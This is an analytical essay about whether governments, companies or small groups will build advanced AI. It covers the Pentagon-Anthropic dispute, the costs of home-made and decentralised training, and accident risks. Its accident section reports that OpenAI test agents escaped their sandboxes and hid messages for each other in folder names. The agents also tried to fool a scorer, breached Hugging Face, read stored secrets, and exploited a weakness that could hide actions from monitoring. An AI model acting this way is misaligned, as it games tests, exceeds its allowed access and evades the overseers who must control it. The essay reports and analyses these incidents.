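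Officials' behaviour is consistent with there being no large secret lead, but does not prove that there is none. In May 2026 Michael described Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, as "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but Ya Libnan reports that it alarmed cryptographers enough to set up an emergency review group. It is notable that a company announced this, because codebreaking is the field in which secret agencies have kept their longest known leads. However, an agency that already knew of the attack would have had good reason to keep quiet.

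A smaller secret programme is much more plausible. If a government started from a company's finished model and used 1% of the original computing power for extra training, it would need about 1,450 chips and 2 megawatts of power over the same 100 days, which an ordinary government building could accommodate. The resulting system might be the best in the world at breaking into foreign networks but no better than the original at anything else. Intelligence agencies very probably have projects of this kind, but they would still depend on a company for the underlying model.

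### The argument for a takeover

The best-known forecast that the US government will take charge comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

He begins with military value, because he expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. The rest of his argument depends on this premise, since without it AI would be another large industry to regulate. The premise depends on AI greatly speeding up its own development, as Shulman and Armstrong had supposed. If it does not, a lead of a few months is only a few months of ordinary progress.

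Aschenbrenner also assumes that officials will ignore the danger for a long time and then react all at once. He cites the Covid outbreak, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows in early March 2020, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI system that hacked critical infrastructure by itself, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027.

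Events have partly matched this forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents followed. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports growing pressure on members of Congress to slow AI down. Yet by December the government had responded only with a task force and a voluntary accord, and nothing like the spending of 2020. Aschenbrenner could answer that governments always react late. That may be true, but it also means that his forecast can hardly be proved wrong before the end of 2028.

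His third premise is that no private company can keep a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its weights. He argues that this alone would force the government to step in with vetted staff, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. Governments do have security skills that companies lack, but they can lend those skills to a company that still decides what to train and when to release it. The premise therefore supports close supervision more than it supports a takeover.

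He also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow once the situation changes every week. For example, rival companies might all need to pause, but none could do so alone without falling behind. These are reasons to want a government project, though whether it would be safe is a separate question. They help predict one only if the officials in power find them convincing. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is about what will happen, so he needs to show that those officials will be convinced.

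His conclusion is broader than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. He would count a joint venture, a "voluntary" merger of the leading companies, or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. Including the last could make the forecast come true too easily, since Boeing builds bombers to the Pentagon's specifications but airliners to its own. The test of who decides depends on whether a company trains its frontier model on a government's orders.

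Maxwell Tabarrok accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises about the growth and military importance of AI but rejects his conclusion. Electricity also spread quickly, gave enormous advantages to countries that had it and became essential to every tank and missile, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. The same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Armed forces bought these things, often as minor customers, and kept secret only the last few steps that turned them into weapons. A foreign power can know everything about generating electricity and still be unable to build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls nearly the whole chain of production.

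Aschenbrenner described raw models as "hobbled", meaning that they need extra software and background knowledge to be useful. Tabarrok uses this point against him, arguing that if this is right, the army can protect its plans and data, which it already knows how to do, and leave the model to the market.

Even in electricity, the government became a producer as well as a customer. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that President Woodrow Wilson began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make ingredients for explosives. Congress later refused to sell them to Henry Ford, and they became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that still exists. But the government took over only one river valley and left most of the industry private.

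A stronger objection to Tabarrok is that models can be stolen. Someone who steals the designs for a power station still has to build it, while someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of the most expensive step for nothing. A government that wants to deny AI to a rival therefore has a reason to guard the model itself. That reason is stronger for tasks where a frontier model is more like a finished weapon than a raw material. A model needs a great deal of military data and equipment to help run a battle, but far less to find a weakness in a foreign bank's software. If governments take control of models, they will probably start with those that are most dangerous straight from the developer.

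### How much control each measure gives

A government can gain influence over an AI company in several ways, most of which stop well short of a takeover. The table shows how many of a project's five main decisions, from what to train to when to release it, each one takes away from the company.

| Measure, from weakest to strongest | What the government gains | Decisions it takes over |
|---|---|---|
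| Purchase contract | Terms for its own use | Part of who gets access |
| Minority shareholding | Dividends, and perhaps some votes | Usually none |
| Priority order | First place in the queue for a product | Part of who gets access, and sometimes how much computing power remains for others |
| Security rules | Vetted staff, guarded sites, limits on sharing | Who gets access, and some safeguards |
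| Merger into a national project | Command of the staff, chips and models | All five |

Partial ownership usually changes less than a security rule, though it sounds more drastic. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but did not take a seat on the board. A "golden share", however, carries a veto over certain actions, so a government that held one in an AI company might be able to stop a release or a sale to foreigners. That power would move partial ownership close to the bottom of the table.

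Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically, the president can issue priority orders, which companies must accept and fill before others. This works best for things a company already makes, such as chips or computing time. It is much less clear that an order could force a company to train a new model without the restrictions it puts on all its products.

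A forced merger would probably need an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Congress could grant that authority, but the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners fairly. Reports of Anthropic's value after it sold shares range from under $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion. Even the lower figure, for just one of the companies, would pay for about 13 years of a modern Manhattan Project. A president could avoid this cost by persuading the owners to cooperate, which may be why Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily.

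### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, a frontier developer, change its terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for autonomous killing in war or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the later court opinion. News reports at the time said Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

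He chose to exclude Claude instead. On 3 March he declared it a supply chain risk, a label governments normally reserve for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in separate courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, did not apply. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, and she permanently blocked that designation.

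The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that it applies even if the supplier means no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

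The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning applies beyond disputes over contract terms, because every developer uses training to shape how its models behave. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with their needs.

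The exclusion stands until the full appeals court acts on Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Anthropic filed the request on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse it, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

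Tomasik had expected the military to seize a leading company's work. The Pentagon did nearly the opposite when it banned itself from using Anthropic's Claude. It would hardly have done so if it had thought Claude was decisive and irreplaceable. Google and OpenAI could supply substitutes, and both had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Competition between suppliers therefore got the Pentagon the terms it wanted, though not from Anthropic, the company it had been pressing to accept them.

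Anthropic says the pressure has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. It still completed what was then the largest share sale in history. Freedom Bunker reports that the day after trading began, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Chipmakers became similarly independent in the 1960s, once civilian customers had become more important to them than the Pentagon. A smaller company that depended mainly on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

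### Plans for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Its proposals were milder than that comparison suggests. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating. These measures, the weaker ones in the table, would have given the companies money and first claim on scarce equipment, and the companies could have kept making most of the decisions.

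Chessen and Martell, one of them a former Pentagon chief AI officer, oppose a secret military project, arguing that it would destroy public trust and encourage a race that China might win because it builds power stations so quickly. They also think a country gains more from using AI throughout its economy than from inventing it first. They prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo, with money for safety research, energy, education and alternatives to current methods. Such a programme would not necessarily leave companies in charge, since NASA, a government agency, ran Apollo. Whether it would be state-led depends on details they do not settle, above all who would choose what to train.

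President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The force is a committee, although Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Michael is one of three other leaders. It is to recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

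The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. On 3 December the force met six companies to set dates for the controls they had promised in September (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

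None of this lets the government make any of the five main decisions, but it does give intelligence and defence officials regular contact with the developers and more knowledge of their failures. A government that later wanted to take control would need that knowledge first, so the force could make a takeover easier even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

Other people want the government to own part of the industry. Trump said in June 2026 that it might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and adds that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control. Adam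 Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technology brings demands for central control, always in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. His point is a good reason to distrust the general argument for control, but it doesn't show whether AI is an exception, as nuclear weapons were.

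The proposal that would transfer the most control to the government came from a company. On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress let the government block training runs and releases. He also proposed compulsory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that only large companies could afford such rules and that they would shut out smaller competitors, according to Ya Libnan. He may be right about the cost. But these powers would give the government more say over what companies train, which safeguards they apply and when they release a model than owning a tenth of each company would, although it still could not order a project it wanted.

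## What small and home-made projects can build

A person or small group without a data centre can run or adapt a model that someone else has released, or train a new one from scratch. All three could be called home-made AI, but their costs range from the price of a gaming computer, which can run a good model, to the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a frontier model.

### Running, adapting and training

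Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, used data up to August 2025 to compare frontier models with those that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The smaller models lagged the frontier by six or seven months on three of the four measures and by about a year on the fourth, which ranks models based on which answers people prefer. Everyday performance may lag further, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

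The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, of which about 9 go to the text in progress and other overheads. Each weight takes about half a byte after compression, so the card can hold roughly 40 billion weights. A model that reasons at length needs more working memory, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion.

The largest open-weight models are far bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Tunguz, and would fill the memory of nearly 50 such cards. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on one RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, in about 18 months. Epoch AI's figures suggest a shorter wait.

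A hobbyist who cannot wait can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested such models by having them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run, at advertised prices, at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the hosting company could notice misuse and refuse service.

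Adapting a model means training it a little further on chosen examples. Suppose a hobbyist has a model with 30 billion weights and 50 million tokens of text, equal to several hundred books. By the rule of six operations for each weight and token, this takes at most

6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A gaming card that performs 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second would finish in 50 hours and use a few dollars' worth of electricity. It lacks the memory to retrain every weight, so hobbyists usually leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

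Adaptation can make a model much better at one job, but it adds little general ability. It can also remove restrictions. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Adapting a model still takes some skill, but it may not for long. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark discusses a test of whether AI agents can adapt other models by themselves, and expects people to build custom systems for brief use and then discard them.

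Training a model from scratch is much harder. The same gaming card would need about 300,000 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in the largest training runs of 2025. A group with $50,000 could rent data-centre chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $50,000 buys 25,000 chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs, and the resulting model would probably be three years or more behind the frontier.

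### How far open-weight models trail

Small groups therefore depend mostly on what companies release. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This estimate treats an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, so the open-weight model may still be slightly worse, and probably is. Under Epoch AI's stricter test, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag was six months.

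AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The longer exercises also have no active defenders, so they are better for comparing models than for judging what a model could do to a well-protected company.

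Both estimates may be too low for AI in general. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, which can make the lag look smaller than it is. The private results may overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Even so, the lag on real work is probably larger than either figure, according to the paper.

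These comparisons cover only released models. If a company holds back its best system for three months, an open-weight model that trails the public frontier by four months trails that system by about seven.

The studies also disagree about the trend. On cyber tasks, the lag has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate has risen from three months, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has widened since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. One reason for the difference is that AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later British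 and American test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models.

A model that trails the frontier can still be good enough for a great deal of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. An attacker likewise needs only a model capable enough for the attack, not the best one available, although a better model may help the defender.

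The companies behind these models are small only compared with OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run alone would cost about $8 million. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing weights, hobbyists would keep the models they had already downloaded but would soon fall much further behind.

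### Training over the internet

Scattered computer owners could escape this dependence by pooling their machines, but slow connections are the main obstacle. Chips in a data centre exchange corrections to the model after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging corrections this often over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion weights.

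Participants get around the problem by communicating less often and sending less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant took 30 training steps alone before sharing anything. From each block of 4,096 corrections, the participant's computer sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest for later rounds. Each correction sent took 14 bits, two for its rough size and twelve for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. Anyone could join without permission, so a separate program tested whether contributions improved the model and penalised participants who appeared to copy others.

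The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier runs that admitted only approved participants, and with Pluralis-8B, the subject of *Agora* (2026). The last column gives shares of a frontier run, taken as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The shares would be smaller against any larger run of 2026.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
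| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model released three years earlier, in 2023. It scored 67.1% against 65.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but did worse on several tests of common sense. This is a respectable result, because LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as much text. Few of the participants can have been hobbyists, though, since each was expected to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which are too expensive for most individuals.

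Pluralis-8B came much closer to the popular image of home-made AI. The 330 machines that contributed to it mostly used consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, and they joined and left throughout the 40 days of training. Each machine held only part of the model, so no single card had to fit all of it. This openness limited the scale of the run, which used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

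Other companies claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release that it had trained one with 107 billion weights in July 2025, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes another with about 100 billion. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of weights, so a very large model trained on little text may have taken less compute than a smaller one trained on a lot.

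Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers would have to contribute an extraordinary number of machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 4% of the frontier run in the table. People will assemble far more equipment when they are paid, as they have for the Bitcoin network, which has some $30 billion worth. Training over the internet also wastes some compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as one in a single data centre to get the same result.

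Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues instead that scattered contributors might eventually beat both companies and states, much as the personal computer displaced the mainframe. The comparison is poor because personal computers succeeded by doing separate jobs for millions of people, whereas a training run has to combine all its machines on one job, the kind of work that slow connections hamper most. Large companies can also use the same methods to link their own data centres.

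### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training also gets cheaper every year. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and better hardware reduces the price of compute. Suppose methods cut the requirement threefold a year and hardware delivers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. The cost of repeating a given result then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. To bring a $500 million run within reach of a group with $50,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes

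ln(10,000) / ln(4.2) = 9.21 / 1.435 ≈ 6.4 years.

If methods improve sixfold a year, the annual factor is 8.4 and the wait shortens to about 4.3 years.

The threefold figure fits past progress. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with less than a sixth of the compute, an improvement of at least 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale, also reports rates of improvement consistent with earlier estimates. But small errors in the rate compound over six years. If methods improved only twofold a year, the wait would be almost nine years.

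Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls about five- to tenfold a year. A small group that can barely afford to run one copy of a model can therefore soon afford to run many.

These figures describe how fast a small group catches up with a fixed point, but the frontier keeps advancing. The company that spent $500 million can use the same better methods and cheaper hardware, so even if its budget stayed the same, it would still have 10,000 times as much compute as the small group after 6.4 years. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then use about 30,000 times as much compute as they do now, and they would also gain from better methods.

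Part of the saving also depends on an earlier developer having paid for the original work. A later developer knows which approach worked and can train a new model on the answers of an older, more expensive one, a technique called distillation. These advantages make it cheaper to catch up but offer little help to anyone trying to reach a new capability first.

### Whether one new idea could put a small group ahead

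The argument that a small group could surprise everyone depends on current methods being very wasteful. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. Nobody knows who will find them, and a good idea can come from someone without a data centre, as Clifford Cocks's did in cryptography. If a similar insight reduced the computing power needed for training enough, a few people with ordinary computers might overtake everyone.

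A tiny group using home equipment has jumped ahead of the rest of the AI field before. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on two gaming graphics cards. It made far fewer errors than its rivals in the main image-recognition competition and changed the direction of AI research.

In 2012, however, no competitor was training similar systems on thousands of times as much compute. To match a $500 million run today, a group with $50,000 would need an idea that improved efficiency 10,000-fold, equivalent to more than eight years of ordinary progress at threefold a year. Even a tenfold improvement, which would be a historic achievement, would only make the group's run equivalent to a $500,000 run using the old methods, a thousandth the size of the leader's.

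The group would also have to keep the idea to itself. Google bought the Toronto researchers' company within months of their victory. Since then, ideas have also spread quickly from leading companies to rivals with fewer chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek released its open-weight equivalent, R1, four months later, though *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems. If a rival with fewer chips can reproduce most of a secret advance in four months, a company with more chips could probably do the same with a small group's idea, and could then apply it with 10,000 times as much compute.

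Small groups also have a harder time finding better methods. Many methods that improve small models stop helping at larger sizes, so researchers need large experiments to learn whether a method works at scale. A lone researcher can now use AI agents to try more ideas, but AI companies have more agents and usually better ones.

These objections do not cover the sudden, cheap discovery that Levin and Maas allowed for. It might make AGI possible on a few gaming cards, and the system might then improve itself so quickly that nobody would have four months to copy it. Nothing in the past decade suggests that this is likely, but past trends are weak evidence about a discovery that would break them. A small group could therefore build AGI first, but this is very unlikely.

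### Why small groups are the hardest to bind

A treaty can bind a government, and a government can inspect the few organisations that control enormous data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these data centres as easy to detect. Hobbyists, by contrast, are numerous, anonymous and spread across many countries, and each needs only consumer gaming hardware. Thresholds and chip registers meant to reach them would also have to cover many people doing nothing dangerous.

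Released weights make this worse because nobody can recall them or, as AISI observes, monitor the private machines that run them. A developer who later discovers a dangerous ability can withdraw a closed model within minutes, but can do almost nothing about copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the worry that training over the internet would make governments lose track of who has enough computing power to train a frontier model. These projects use at most a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier run, so they don't yet justify that worry about frontier models. They matter more for rules on smaller models, because a network whose members come and go has no single building to inspect and may have no owner who can shut it down.

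Governments can still limit small groups indirectly by persuading a few companies not to release the weights of dangerous models. This could work for years, since small groups get nearly all their ability from those companies, but it cannot work indefinitely if methods and hardware keep improving. Small groups stay behind only because the leading companies keep advancing. If an agreement stopped those companies, a group with $50,000 could, under the assumptions above, reach the forbidden level in about 6.4 years without downloading a model. It would take longer if the agreement also slowed research into better methods, and less time for a group with more money.

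## Accidents, theft and loss of control under each kind of developer

A developer can cause great harm without intending to. Its system may do things nobody wanted, a thief may copy the model, or soldiers may rely on it before it works properly. An army might be good at preventing theft but bad at admitting accidents, so this section compares developers on each danger separately. Most of the recent evidence on accidents comes from companies, which run the most capable systems and have published some of their failures.

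### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of AI agents were in the test. Each had to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

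The sandboxes shared one server, from which agents could download software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this server to leave each other messages, at first in files and later hidden in folder names. They also found flaws that let them make the server fetch pages from the internet.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI later let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examine the records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the researchers, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read online that the test's scorer also checked how an agent had reached its answer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that they attacked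 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how agents reached their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these figures and lists several times when OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier.

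| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages on the server and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and moved through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
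| 4–8 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the attack |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research cluster | Saw an alert on 19 July, linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July |

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

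OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, so this was not quite a full loss of control. For about seven weeks, though, nobody with the power to stop them understood. Some employees had seen parts of the problem, but what they knew did not reach the right people, and a better sandbox would not have fixed that communication failure.

OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their permitted tools failed, and some earned rewards for it. The agents in the July test had worked for unusually long periods on tasks that may have been impossible. Neither factor depends on who owns the project, so a military laboratory that trained agents in the same way and set them the same tasks should expect much the same result.

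### Other incidents and the pauses that followed

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others copied public material from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere. The AI evaluator Transluce says that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried to hack the education site and failed. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

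On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot to try to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours more, because an automatic stop had failed and staff were confused about what had happened. OpenAI noticed the trouble much faster than in July, when it took a week, but was still slow to act on it.

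After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. After the September incident, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents look for ways out of their sandboxes. The agents found some, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after making repairs. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

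These pauses show that a company can stop work while competitors continue, at least briefly. But OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough. In a separate review, METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. In October the reviewers said they had not checked the repairs.

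### How disclosure distorts the comparison

Companies have far more known accidents than armies, but these counts depend on how much each discloses, so they don't show which is more dangerous. Suppose a company and a classified military project each had 20 serious incidents, and the company disclosed 80% of them while the project disclosed 5%. The public would hear of 16 company incidents and one military incident. These rates are hypothetical, because nobody outside the secret programmes knows the real ones.

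If a classified project's agents had attacked Hugging Face, they would also have left traces on the company's servers. Hugging Face might still have announced the breach, but it would probably have blamed foreign hackers. The officials responsible for the project could then have kept its records secret, much as Soviet officials hid for over a decade that a deadly anthrax leak had come from a military site.

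OpenAI's disclosure was far from complete. It asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7–13 July, so their report does not cover the missed warnings of May and June. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI has not published the agents' exact instructions. The researchers still learned enough to correct the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Other developers can now check whether their own agents share a server that could serve as a message board, which they could not have learned to do from an accident that stayed classified.

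Hobbyists are likely to disclose the least, because many would not notice that anything had gone wrong. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and someone running one at home has no security team to monitor it. The July agents were dangerous partly because they pooled the computing power of about 1,200 runs, which no home computer can provide. Accidents in any one home-made project are therefore likely to be smaller for now, but there could be many more of them.

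### Secrecy and obedience in a state project

Secrecy can cause accidents as well as hide them. Workers on a classified project usually know only what their jobs require, so someone who sees a fault may not be allowed to discuss it with the person who would recognise its importance. A 1983 test of a Chernobyl-type reactor showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the emergency button in 1986.

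Military rank makes safety problems harder to report. An officer who says a system is unsafe may delay a superior's programme and damage both their careers. The officer cannot easily resign and go to a newspaper, and anyone who reveals classified information risks prison. Company employees face pressure too, especially when they own shares, but they can move to a competitor and usually risk no more than a lawsuit.

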